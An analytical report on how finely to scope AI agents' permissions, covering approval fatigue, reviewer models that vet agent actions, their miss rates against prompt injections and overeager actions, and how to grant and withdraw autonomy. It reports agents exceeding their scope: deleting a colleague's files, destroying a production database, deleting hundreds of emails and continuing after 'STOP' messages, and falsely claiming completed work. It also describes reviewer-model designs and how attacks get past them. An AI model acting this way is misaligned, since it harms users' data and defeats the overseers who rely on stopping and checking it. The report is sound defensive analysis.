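People do tidy up their permissions, but slowly, and they adopted the coarser setting about twice as fast as the finer one that GitHub recommends. These were popular, active projects, which are probably better maintained than most. Most of an agent's permissions will likewise stay at the default, so a narrow default helps its owner more than a very fine set of options.

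Researchers who tried to refine role-based access control for people met a similar obstacle. Parkinson and colleagues describe a version in which users paid for permissions from a budget. Its designers worried that making so many budget decisions would burden users, and found that having to assign a cost to every task was a barrier to adoption. An agent wouldn't tire of comparing prices, but a person would still have to set them.

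### Approval fatigue

Fine scopes also take up people's attention, because the agent has to ask whenever it needs to do something outside its scope. *Aegis OS* (2026) estimates how often this happens, using records of 52 real coding sessions with 28,087 tool calls. Under a fairly ordinary set of allow rules, which covered edits inside the repository and common commands such as running the tests, the agent would still have had to ask permission for 28.5% of its calls, including deletions and chains of commands. That makes 8,016 prompts, or about 154 per session. At five seconds per prompt, which the paper assumes elsewhere, answering them would take about 13 minutes per session.

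Those sessions were unusually long, at about 540 calls each. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that a user typically gives about four instructions per session, each of which sets off around ten actions. At the same rate, a session of about 40 actions would produce about 11 prompts, which a conscientious person could read. But some instructions set off more than 100 actions.

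People approve almost all of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the approval rate as 93%, and by August 2026 Anthropic was reporting 97%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. OpenAI's reviewer model approves about 99%.

Better evidence comes from Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, in which 13.6% of the testers refused. The rate was about 17% early in a session but fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In a session with 154 prompts, two-thirds come after the fiftieth. The drop is what we would expect from fatigue, but fatigue might not explain all of it, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

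According to Anthropic, the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, a much higher rate than for smaller requests. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but the rate fits how people divide the work. In the study of 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A prompt about a single command concerns the part they have mostly handed over. An organisation with limited human attention would probably do better to focus it on plans and on the few actions that nobody can undo.

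### Do narrow scopes lead to broad ones?

Critics argue that very fine scopes defeat their own purpose. Each boundary produces requests that interrupt people, who then look for the quickest way to stop the requests. This is usually a rule much broader than anything they would have approved at the start. A company that began with 9,000 careful cells could then end up with less protection than one that began with 360.

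Several findings fit this account. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used automatic approval for every action in about 20% of them, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff let Codex run any command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no approvals and no sandbox.

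Claude Code users did much the same. In June 2026, 5% of active command-line users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts.

None of this shows that the fine scopes caused the broad ones, because none of these sources compares the rules that similar users ended up with after being given permissions of different widths. Experienced users may auto-approve more often because they have learned what the agent does well. People who like giving an agent freedom may also be more likely to keep using it for 750 sessions. And as Anthropic points out, Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the increase may come from users switching to a setting they already preferred.

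Another possible reason the `python` rules are too broad is that developers had no suitable narrower option. A developer may want her agent to run Python scripts freely but not delete files with them, and a rule that matches the text of a command can't express that. A sandbox that lets any script run but limits which files it can change would solve her problem without a finer rule.

Experienced users haven't stopped supervising either. They interrupt Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Neither reason has much to do with catching dangerous actions. Interrupting also works only if there is time, so it would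 be good enough for a bad edit but not for the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

The evidence does support the weaker claim that people will change a permission system that constantly prompts them, and that is enough for practical purposes. An owner can check whether this is happening by counting the prompts her agents produce and reading the rules her staff have added since she last looked.

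### Handing the approvals to a model

An organisation can grant an agent broad permissions and have a reviewer model judge the risky actions one at a time, instead of writing finer rules. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read and search files without review. It can also edit files inside the project without review, because version control makes those edits easy to inspect and reverse. Most other actions go to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, unless a narrow allow rule covers them.

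Auto mode ignores broad allow rules, such as "anything run through Python", because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review. In Codex, a rule like that can remove the boundary that the reviewer guards, so OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users to allow specific commands like `cargo test` instead.

Claude Code's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't lead the reviewer to a bad decision, and the tool output because planted instructions arrive through it. The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no check that errs on the side of blocking. If this check flags an action, the model evaluates the action again with more reasoning. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents at Anthropic, compared with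 0.4% for the two stages together.

When the reviewer blocks something, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. It stops and asks a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm usually leads to one retry, so a cautious reviewer is much less disruptive than a cautious set of permission prompts.

OpenAI's version reviews actions that would cross the sandbox's limits. OpenAI calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the limits on files and networks stay the same and only the approver changes. OpenAI's illustrative snapshot covers 720 actions, each of which would have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewer denied seven of them. Codex found another way to proceed in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three.

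If the user disagrees with a denial, she can approve that exact action for one retry, though the reviewer still checks it again. This exception is narrower than any rule she would want to maintain by hand, and it needs no upkeep because it expires after one use.

### How much the reviewers miss

The most common danger in ordinary use is an overeager action, where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. It might use a password it happened to find, or delete something that seemed to be in the way. Both companies have tested their reviewer models on such actions and on attacks.

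| Reviewer | What it reviewed | Stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid testers | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, one each | 13.6% |
| Auto mode | the same commands | 89% |
| Auto mode, at launch | 52 real overeager actions | 83% |
| Auto mode, at launch | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 94.3% |
| Codex's reviewer | synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Codex's reviewer | synthetic prompt injections | 99.3% |

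Only the first two rows cover the same actions, so the table can't show which company's reviewer is better. The 83% is the most realistic figure, because the actions came from real sessions, but also the least precise. The reviewer missed about nine of the 52, and with so small a sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 99.3% covers three kinds of attack, and it fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included other kinds, such as destructive deletions. They considered most of the additional misses too minor to matter.

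The reviewer model is clearly better than an inattentive person. In Anthropic's test, auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. Using both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone, so a company would gain almost no protection by keeping a tired human approver behind the reviewer model.

Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually checks every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure. Nobody seems to have measured how many overeager actions such a person would stop. The 52 actions can't show this, because Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set favours actions that people can recognise.

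Later figures give this qualified support. In May and June 2026, Anthropic looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, another model graded the harm, and the sample included only flagged sessions, so the difference may not be entirely due to the reviewer. Separately, Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic cases designed to get past it. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the reviewer.

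Results from a company's own synthetic tests may not hold up elsewhere. In the outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts when Codex ran with full access, and in 5.83% with its reviewer on. That reduction of about 70% is much smaller than one would expect from a 99.3% detection rate. However, the evaluation used its own browser tools, and OpenAI had updated its reviewer before the results came out.

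How much an organisation gains from a reviewer depends on how much harm a mistake does. For example, the agent that gets 1% of its deletions wrong has an owner who can tolerate only one wrong deletion in 25,000. If a reviewer stops 83% of the wrong ones, about one in every 590 deletions the agent attempts will still be a mistake that gets through, which is more than 40 times her limit. Edits that cost $10 to revert don't need a reviewer. A reviewer is most useful for the actions in between, which are too harmful to leave unchecked and too frequent for a person to read.

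A reviewer model also checks whether an action is dangerous or authorised, not whether it is accurate. If the agent types the wrong phone number into a customer's record, the reviewer will probably approve the update because it is permitted and looks harmless. Both products leave some actions unreviewed. Codex's reviewer doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could exploit this. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he plans to work harder on running agents without access to anything they could harm, because frontier models have proved so good at getting through firewalls.

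### A reviewer can't apply a rule that nobody gave it

Anthropic examined the overeager actions its reviewer model had missed and found that the model had usually identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer would treat this as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Each agent carried out 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change in each task, but the user's request often left this out. In one case, the user asked the agent to remove old experiment files for a range of tickets.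 The agent was allowed to delete only the user's own files, but it also tried to delete a colleague's, and the reviewer approved.

The researchers recorded the agents' actions and submitted them to the reviewers twice, first with the original request and then with that request plus a sentence stating the permitted scope.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
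| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The "before" figures measure something different from the 83% and 90% detection rates above, though they look far worse beside them. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. A careful person with the same information might well have approved them too. The benchmark's scopes are deliberately vague, so these rates shouldn't be taken as typical of everyday use.

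Better models didn't solve the problem. OpenAI had found in its tests that more powerful models are better at recognising both risk and what the user intends, but here a stronger model in Codex approved 82 of the 84 out-of-scope actions, compared with 77 for the usual one. In Claude Code, switching to Claude Opus 5.5 cut the misses from 10 to 1 out of 24 because the model refused to answer any of the second-stage questions, and Claude Code counts a refusal as a block. On another set of 224 permitted actions, the number blocked rose from 23 to 134.

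Seeing the output of earlier tool calls helped reviewers only when the scope was stated. Across ten model settings in a common test, reviewers missed 58% of out-of-scope actions when given the original requests and 62% when they could also read that output. With the scope stated, they missed 9% without the output and 2% with it. The output mattered most when a command identified a job only by its number, since the reviewer couldn't otherwise tell whose job it was. These results show a drawback of Anthropic's decision to hide tool output from its reviewer, which keeps planted instructions out but also hides who owns the thing the agent is about to delete.

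The reviewer doesn't always enforce even a clear rule. Codex's reviewer rates both how well the request authorises an action and how risky the action is. When the scope was stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, but still approved 16 of them, mostly on the grounds that the effect would be small or reversible. A limit that must always hold should therefore be built into the credential.

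Stating the scope to the agents brought the largest benefit, before any review took place. When they repeated the 128 tasks this way, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended exactly as they should rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Qwen Code improved only from 21% to 49%, because it often left tasks unfinished for other reasons.

Eight statements covered all 128 tasks. Each statement named the environment, the owner and, in most cases, the software component that the agent could touch. An owner can keep eight statements up to date much more easily than thousands of cells. In Claude Code, Anthropic lets organisations give the reviewer some of this information by telling it which repositories, storage and web domains they trust.

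However, Yang and colleagues took their statements from the answer key, so every one was complete and correct. They didn't test what happens when an owner forgets a condition or gets one wrong, as owners sometimes will. They also didn't include attackers. The experiment suggests that a reviewer model can take over most of the approving, but a person still has to decide what the agent may touch.

### Splitting the work among narrow agents

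Another way to keep grants narrow is to divide a job among several agents, each with only the permissions for its own part. This can separate permissions that are dangerous together, so that the agent that reads strangers' text can't also see private data. But it increases the upkeep. If each of the company's 20 agents became a team of nine, the table would grow from 9,000 cells to 81,000 before any grouping.

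Delegation also makes an agent's actions harder to review. A helper agent gets its instructions from the main agent, and a reviewer that sees only the helper's session would mistake them for the user's. Anthropic therefore has the reviewer check the task when the main agent hands it over, then check the helper's actions when the result comes back. A job with eight subtasks needs 16 of these checks in addition to the ordinary ones.

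A team may also overlook problems that a single agent would have caught. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient. Nobody could meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose which to favour.

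The teams' programs caught fewer of the sick patients. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and between 1 and 5 for two less capable models. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the gap ranged from 3 to 17 points, and Mythos Preview had the smallest. A team's result on one task would therefore have been a poor guide to its result on the other.

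Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. The programmers worked on their own modules, and the teams were less likely to run the whole system on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Statistically, those three differences accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but much less of it on the recommender.

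Several obvious remedies didn't reliably help, including adding a group chat, having the agents review each other's work, and requiring programmers to report safety concerns to the manager. The best results came from putting one programmer in charge of the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. On the sepsis task, this combination raised the share of patients caught to about 32 percentage points above the ordinary team's, enough to match a single agent.

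The study did not vary how wide the agents' permissions were, so it is not evidence against narrow permissions. All nine agents could run shell commands in one shared workspace, and every programmer could edit any file there. The programmers stayed within their own modules because of how the manager had divided the work. The safety lead's new authority was also an instruction, since it already had the access.

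Narrow permissions could make the problem worse. If each programmer could open only its own module, none of them could run the complete program and discover that it was missing patients. An organisation that splits work this way should give at least one agent enough access to test the whole system, and make that agent responsible for the result. It is less clear whether that agent also needs permission to change everyone's files. The lead in the study had that permission, and the arrangement in which agents could only report problems to the manager did not close the gap. But nobody tested a lead that could inspect everything without being able to change it.

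## Extending a grant to a neighbouring tool or domain, and withdrawing it

Suppose the agent that repairs builds has made 300 fixes in one private repository, none of them bad. Colleagues now want it to work in a second private repository, release code to customers through the deployment tool, and look after the owner's mailbox. Its record justifies a different answer to each request.

### Comparing the old setting with the new one

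Before testing anything, the owner can compare each new setting with the old one on five points.

| | Second private repository | Deployment tool | Mailbox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operations | same | new: releasing code | new: reading, sending and deleting mail |
| Worst consequence | same: a bad branch to discard | an outage for customers | leaked or lost correspondence |
| Trust in the inputs | same: the team's own code | same | anyone can write to it |
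| Harness | same | same | same, but handling far more text |
| Feedback on mistakes | same: tests fail within minutes | slower: monitoring and complaints | poor: a wrong reply may bring no answer at all |

Each of these differences affects the evidence she needs. If the operations are new, most of the 300 fixes tested nothing relevant, so she should discount them heavily. If mistakes would have worse consequences, she needs a lower failure rate, and therefore more runs to establish it. If strangers can write what the agent reads, she needs to test it with planted attacks as well as ordinary runs. A new harness can change how well the same model performs. Poor feedback is easy to overlook, because the agent's record looks clean when nobody notices its mistakes.

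### From dry run to grant

The agent can then earn the new grant in four stages:

1. Dry run: the agent works on a copy, or writes down what it would do, and nothing takes effect. It moves on after 14 correct results in a row, which rule out a failure rate above 20%, provided it also stays within its limits on every planted test.
2. Approval: its actions take effect, but a person approves each one. It moves on when its proposals, as they stood before anyone corrected them, reach the number of clean runs that the owner's limit requires.
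3. Audit: the agent acts alone, up to a daily cap, and someone checks every action while there is still time to undo it. It moves on after the same number of clean runs again, because only this stage shows how it behaves when nobody is about to check.
4. Grant: it acts without asking, with an expiry date and occasional spot checks.

An action that nobody can undo should stop at approval, since an audit would find the mistake too late.

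The owner has to check results herself rather than rely on the agent's report or a single passing score. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined five agent configurations on 108 benchmark tasks. Every model had some passing runs with no traceable computation behind the answer, and some false claims of completion. Between 18% and 46% of tasks changed score band over five runs. If the same few tasks make up most of the new work, she should repeat each of them several times.

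She also has to check that the approver is still reading. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) recommends planting test cases from time to time. If the approver accepts a planted bad release, the approvals around it shouldn't count either.

A strict test also holds back many good agents. For a 10% limit on the failure rate, the owner needs 29 runs with no failures, or 46 with at most one. An agent with a true failure rate of 2% would pass the 29-run test 56% of the time and the 46-run test 77% of the time. The longer test is probably worth the 17 extra runs, but the owner must choose it before starting.

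Some permissions should stay out of an agent's reach however well it performs. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose that the user fix a ceiling *B* when she issues the grant. If the system later proposes to give the agent authority *P*, the agent gets only the part that falls within the ceiling, *P* ∩ *B*. Good results can then change the agent's authority within the ceiling but can't raise the ceiling itself. Zhang and Zhang propose this because the test results and task histories that count in the agent's favour often come from its own session, so an agent under an attacker's influence could help to justify its own promotion. In the GitHub example, the owner would leave changes to the agent's own permissions outside *B*.

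### The second repository

All five points match, so the agent can start at the audit stage. The owner's limit for low-stakes, reversible edits like these is 20%, so 14 clean fixes are enough to justify the grant, even if she gives the earlier 300 no weight. She needs the old record only to skip the dry run and the approvals.

The answer would change if the second repository were public. Strangers could then give the agent text to read and see what it wrote, so she would have to start by testing it with planted attacks and give it no access to private code in those sessions.

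### The deployment tool

Suppose each release the agent makes without asking saves $20 of someone's time, and a bad release costs $2,000 in lost business and repairs. The owner can then tolerate one bad release in 100, and it takes 299 clean releases to show that the agent meets that limit. At five releases a week, the approval stage alone would last more than a year. The 300 code fixes hardly help, because they never tested whether the agent picks the right version or environment. At a weight of 0.01, they would count as three releases.

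Reducing the cost of a bad release is quicker. If the deployment tool cuts that cost to $200 by automatically restoring the previous version when errors rise, the limit on the failure rate becomes 10% and the agent needs 29 clean runs. Approval and audit would each take about six weeks.

Automatically restoring the old code may not restore data that a release has deleted or altered, so a person should continue to handle releases that change the database. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups recovered only part of the data.

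### The mailbox

"Look after my mailbox" combines several permissions that should be decided separately. Filing messages is easy to reverse. If the owner can tolerate one wrong filing in 20, she needs to see 59 filings in a row without an error, which a busy mailbox provides in a day. She doesn't need a count for drafting as long as she reads every draft before sending it.

Sending is much harder to justify. To show that fewer than 1% of its replies are wrong, the agent would need 299 correct replies in a row, which would take about a month at 15 per working day. Even then, sending to strangers should still require approval, because ordinary replies don't test whether the agent resists planted instructions. Permanent deletion should stay out of the grant, since archiving does almost the same job.

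People seem to make a similar distinction by instinct. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 participants rated how much they wanted to approve an agent's actions in several tasks. The average was 4.65 for drafting an email and between 2.50 and 2.85 for three advisory or low-stakes tasks. The sample was small, and the ratings measure comfort rather than risk.

A trial on a test mailbox can mislead. Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, told the agent OpenClaw to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval. It had behaved well on a small test inbox for weeks, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, but on her real inbox it deleted hundreds of messages. Yue's explanation, quoted by Willison, is that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness shortens the conversation to make room. Compaction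 removed her instruction to wait.

A hasty comparison might have passed this move because the operations and the harness had not changed. But the worst consequence had changed, since the agent could now delete messages that someone needed instead of test messages. A dry run on a full-sized copy of the inbox might have exposed the problem without losing any real messages. A permission rule in the harness that required approval for each deletion would have been safer still, because compaction can remove instructions from the model's context but does not affect the harness's rules.

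### AWS's graduated autonomy

Some organisations would rather automate promotion than judge each request. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, published in August 2026, describes a system that scores each agent from 0 to 100 on its last 50 actions and uses the score to set the agent's tier. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%.

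| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T1 | 0–40 | read and list |
| T2 | 41–70 | also write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| T3 | 71–90 | execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4 | 91–100 | everything, with audit afterwards |

Every agent starts at T1, however well it did in testing. To move up a tier, it has to keep its score above the promotion threshold for a window of 50 actions. That threshold is five points above the bottom of the new tier, while demotion happens at the bottom, so an agent that enters T3 at 76 stays there until it drops to 71. If its safety score falls below a separate floor, or the system detects a prompt injection, it moves down at once.

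The five-point margin looks about right. If an agent is right 90% of the time, chance alone changes its accuracy score by about 4 points from one window to the next. Since accuracy is a quarter of the total, this moves the overall score by about 1 point, too little to flip the agent between tiers.

The single score is a more serious weakness. Suppose 48 of an agent's last 50 actions were correct code fixes and the other two were releases that broke the product. Its accuracy is 96%, and if its other scores are perfect, its total is 99. It qualifies for T4, which requires a total of 96, even though both its releases failed. The safety floor might not help, because the safety score measures whether the agent respects boundaries and uses permitted tools, and an agent can do both and still ship a broken release. Even if all 50 actions were successful releases, the true failure rate for releases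 could still be as high as 5.8%.

AWS also checks each tool call at a gateway outside the agent's process, and a single rule that forbids an action overrides any rules that permit it. An organisation can therefore permanently ban an action, such as deleting databases, at every tier, which would provide the ceiling that Zhang and Zhang want. But AWS describes T4 as full access and gives no figures on how well the scheme works.

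Another ladder, Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), requires an agent to spend at least eight weeks at the third level, with accuracy above 99% and no critical incidents, before it can become fully autonomous within its domain. The agent must also undergo adversarial testing and be approved by a risk committee. An agent that made two clean releases a week would meet the accuracy requirement with 16 releases in those eight weeks, but its true failure rate could still be 17%. At an earlier level, more than 95% of the agent's recommendations must be accepted. Claude Code users were approving 93% of permission prompts when Anthropic introduced auto mode, so an agent could come close to meeting that requirement partly because its approvers are tired.

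### What it costs to keep a score for each domain

The obvious fix is to score each domain separately, as Weber and Taneja do for each skill. In their scheme, an agent moves from observing to drafting in isolation, then to drafting for approval, then to acting alone. After the observation stage, each promotion requires a correction rate that is both low and lower than it was three windows earlier, as well as a person's recorded authorisation. Demotion is automatic. Read literally, the requirement to improve would block an agent that needed no corrections in either window, because its rate would not have fallen. Their pilot tested ways to restore the quality of an agent's answers, but not whether the promotion rule picks the right agents.

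Scoring each domain separately takes much more data. With AWS's window of 50 actions, it would take 1,500 actions to fill the windows for 30 domains. An agent that makes two releases a week would take 25 weeks to fill one window. The owner could shorten the window to ten actions, but the accuracy score would then vary by about 9 points through chance, so the owner would need to allow a larger margin.

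*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) takes separation about as far as it can go. It proposes trust scores for deciding between agents that share a memory, and trust never crosses from one domain to another. For high-stakes decisions it uses a cautious lower estimate of the success rate, the Wilson bound. With *n* successes and no failures this equals

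*n*/(*n* + 3.84),

so ten clean results give 0.72 and it takes 73 to reach 0.95. Trust also drifts back towards 0.5, with a half-life of 30 days. A perfect score falls below 0.95 after five days without activity, and to 0.75 after a month. A rule like this would keep an agent that does the monthly accounts on probation forever, however well it did them.

*Deterministic Conflict Resolution* is strict for a good reason, which is to stop a compromised agent from building a reputation on easy work and using it elsewhere. But that matters only where there is something worth attacking. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says a general reputation score can justify standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks, while permissions in high-stakes domains have to adapt to the risk. For the GitHub owner, this would mean keeping one record for fixes across all similar repositories, another for releases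 and a third for mail.

She could also base an agent's autonomy in each area on its record there, but review all its grants after a serious failure in any area. A single score is most misleading when used to promote an agent, because good work in one area then gives it more freedom in another. Using a single score for demotion does less harm, since a serious failure often reveals something about the agent's other work.

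### When an old grant no longer fits

A grant can become unsafe without any failure. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes valid evidence from evidence that still applies. If the vendor replaces the model, the 300 fixes are still a true record of what the old version did, but they may not apply to the new one.

Shajari proposes recording what each piece of evidence depends on, so that a change triggers a review of only the grants it affects. A new model version affects every grant. If the deployment tool gains an option to delete an environment, only the grants that include that tool need review. If the agent starts reading customers' bug reports, the owner has to repeat the injection tests for every grant the agent can use in the same session, even though its model and tools haven't changed.

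Sometimes the agent stays the same but its circumstances change. Shajari's example is a trading agent evaluated on the assumption of a fairly calm market. When the market is in turmoil, the agent's authority should shrink, perhaps to smaller positions or to recommendations only. Similarly, if somebody makes a private GitHub repository public, the agent, the token and the rules stay the same, but strangers can now read everything the agent writes there.

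Zhang and Zhang note that a check on tools would also miss a change of task phase. An agent that moves from testing code to releasing it may use the same model and tools, but its mistakes now reach customers. They also warn that a tool's description can stay the same while the service behind it changes. Cancelling the grant after any change would catch both cases but would also cancel grants over harmless updates, so they suggest that each grant list the kinds of change that do not cancel it. A weakened sandbox or a disabled log should never be on that list, because the grant was safe only with those protections. Their proposal is a formal model, and they have not measured how often grants become outdated or how much needless re-approval the proposal would cause.

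AWS tests every change to an agent's prompt, configuration or tool definitions before release, and blocks the release if the agent makes even one unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test case. These tests wouldn't catch a change the vendor makes to a hosted model without notice. AWS also mixes synthetic cases with known correct behaviour into live traffic, which might catch such a change.

Requalifying can take so long that the agent hardly ever holds the grant. Approval and audit for the deployment tool took about 12 weeks. If the vendor replaces the model every three months and each new version starts again, the agent will spend nearly all its time on probation. The owner can shorten this by replaying old releases on a copy of the system, which takes a day or so and would expose gross errors. She can also give partial weight to the old version's record. If it made 200 clean releases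 and each counts as 0.1, the new version needs only nine more to reach 29. A planted-attack test must be run again from the start, because resistance to injection may have changed even if the quality of the releases has not.

### Withdrawing one grant or all of them

After an honest mistake, the owner usually only needs to withdraw the agent's autonomy by going back to approving each action. If the agent has bypassed a restriction, the owner should also withdraw its access by revoking its credentials, because a rule in the harness can't stop a request that doesn't pass through the harness.

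How many grants to withdraw depends mainly on what caused the failure.

| What happened | What to withdraw |
| --- | --- |
| Bad fixes in one repository exceed the limit | autonomy in that repository |
| The deployment tool reported the wrong environment and a release failed | autonomy with that tool, until someone repairs it |
| The agent obeyed an instruction in an email | autonomy wherever it reads strangers' text |
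| The agent used a credential nobody had given it, or changed its own permissions | autonomy and access everywhere |
| Damage is continuing and nobody knows why | everything, immediately |

This table doesn't include a single bad fix because the owner accepted a failure rate of up to 20% for fixes, and one failure in 50 is within that limit. She may still want to restrict the agent. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users were significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent made a mistake. That reluctance is sensible only if the mistake is relevant to the permission.

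An owner needs a way to stop an agent that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Yue sent OpenClaw four messages in three minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept deleting, and she had to run to its host computer to stop it. AWS's emergency stop is a gateway rule that denies every tool call and typically takes effect within seconds. After a stop like this, the owner can work out the cause and restore permissions for low-risk, reversible actions first.

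Withdrawing a grant also has to cover actions already in the queue. In an example from Shajari, an agent's trading limit shrinks after a trade is approved but before it goes through. A system that checked only at approval would still execute the trade. Shajari gives the agent's authority a version number that rises with every change. A trade approved under version 41 fails if the current version is 42, and needs fresh approval. Shajari tested this with a simulated broker, so the results show that the mechanism can work in one kind of system. For the GitHub agent, the deployment tool would check the grant when it releases the code, not when someone schedules the release. The owner also has to stop any helpers the agent has started. AWS limits a delegated action to the lowest tier in the chain, so demoting the main agent also restricts its helpers.

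To regain a grant, the agent should return to the approval stage once someone has fixed the cause of the problem, and complete a new count of clean runs. If the cause was a bad instruction, the earlier record is still some evidence about the agent. If nobody found the cause, the earlier clean runs should count for little, because they evidently didn't test whatever went wrong.

### Hospitals, pilots and driverless cars

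Hospitals have had to decide how finely to scope doctors' permissions, which they call privileges, and many grant a core bundle. UCLA Health's *Criteria Based Core Privileges* defines this as the activities that any adequately trained physician in a specialty should be able to perform. New technologies, high-risk procedures and work that crosses specialties usually fall outside it. Even for activities inside the bundle, CMS (2004), the US agency that runs Medicare, told hospital inspectors that a practitioner's ability to perform each one "must be assessed and not assumed". Joint Commission's *Privileging Process*, guidance from a body that accredits hospitals, allows bundles as long as the hospital removes anything the applicant isn't competent to do.

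Joint Commission's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)* required a trial period for every new privilege, even when the doctor already had a good record elsewhere in the hospital. CMS also bars hospitals from granting privileges for procedures they can't support, however skilled the doctor. An owner could apply a similar rule by refusing an agent autonomy with any tool if her staff can't detect or undo the mistakes it makes with that tool.

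The comparison fails in two ways. A core bundle works because all surgeons in a specialty are trained in everything it covers, while an agent can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks easier. CMS also requires a reappraisal at least every 24 months, which suits surgeons, whose skills change slowly, but not an agent whose model the vendor may replace several times in that period.

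Pilot ratings depend partly on the size and power of the aircraft. A pilot with a class rating, for example for single-engine land planes, can fly many small models without a separate rating for each. eCFR's *Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements* requires a rating for the specific type for large aircraft, turbojets and powered-lift aircraft. Related experience can still affect how a pilot trains for a new rating. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) made the use of simulators in training for a turbojet rating depend on prior experience, such as a rating for another turbojet of the same class.

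An owner could copy this by using one grant for small, similar repositories and separate grants for powerful tools. However, aircraft of one type change little from week to week, and regulators must approve significant changes, whereas a supplier can alter a tool overnight. Simulators for pilots must also meet official standards of realism. Nobody certifies that a test mailbox resembles a real one, and Yue's test mailbox was not similar enough to her real one.

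Driverless cars are the closest comparison to AI agents, because the driver is also software and every car in a fleet can run the same version. Their developers define an operating domain, such as certain streets, speeds and weather, and extend it step by step. Waymo's record in other cities gives some reason to trust its cars in a new one, and driving there then tests how they handle the differences. When an agent's owner adds a repository, she can likewise combine the agent's record in other repositories with evidence from its work in the new one.

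Doing so for a mailbox would be riskier. Other drivers rarely try to make a Waymo crash, but people do write emails to hijack agents, and an attack that works once can work again on every copy. A car can measure its location and the weather, so it can often tell when it is about to leave its domain, and then pull over. An agent may not notice that a task has moved beyond what its owner tested. If it notices halfway through a release, stopping could leave customers with a half-updated system. The trial should therefore include interrupting the agent partway through a task and checking that the system recovers.
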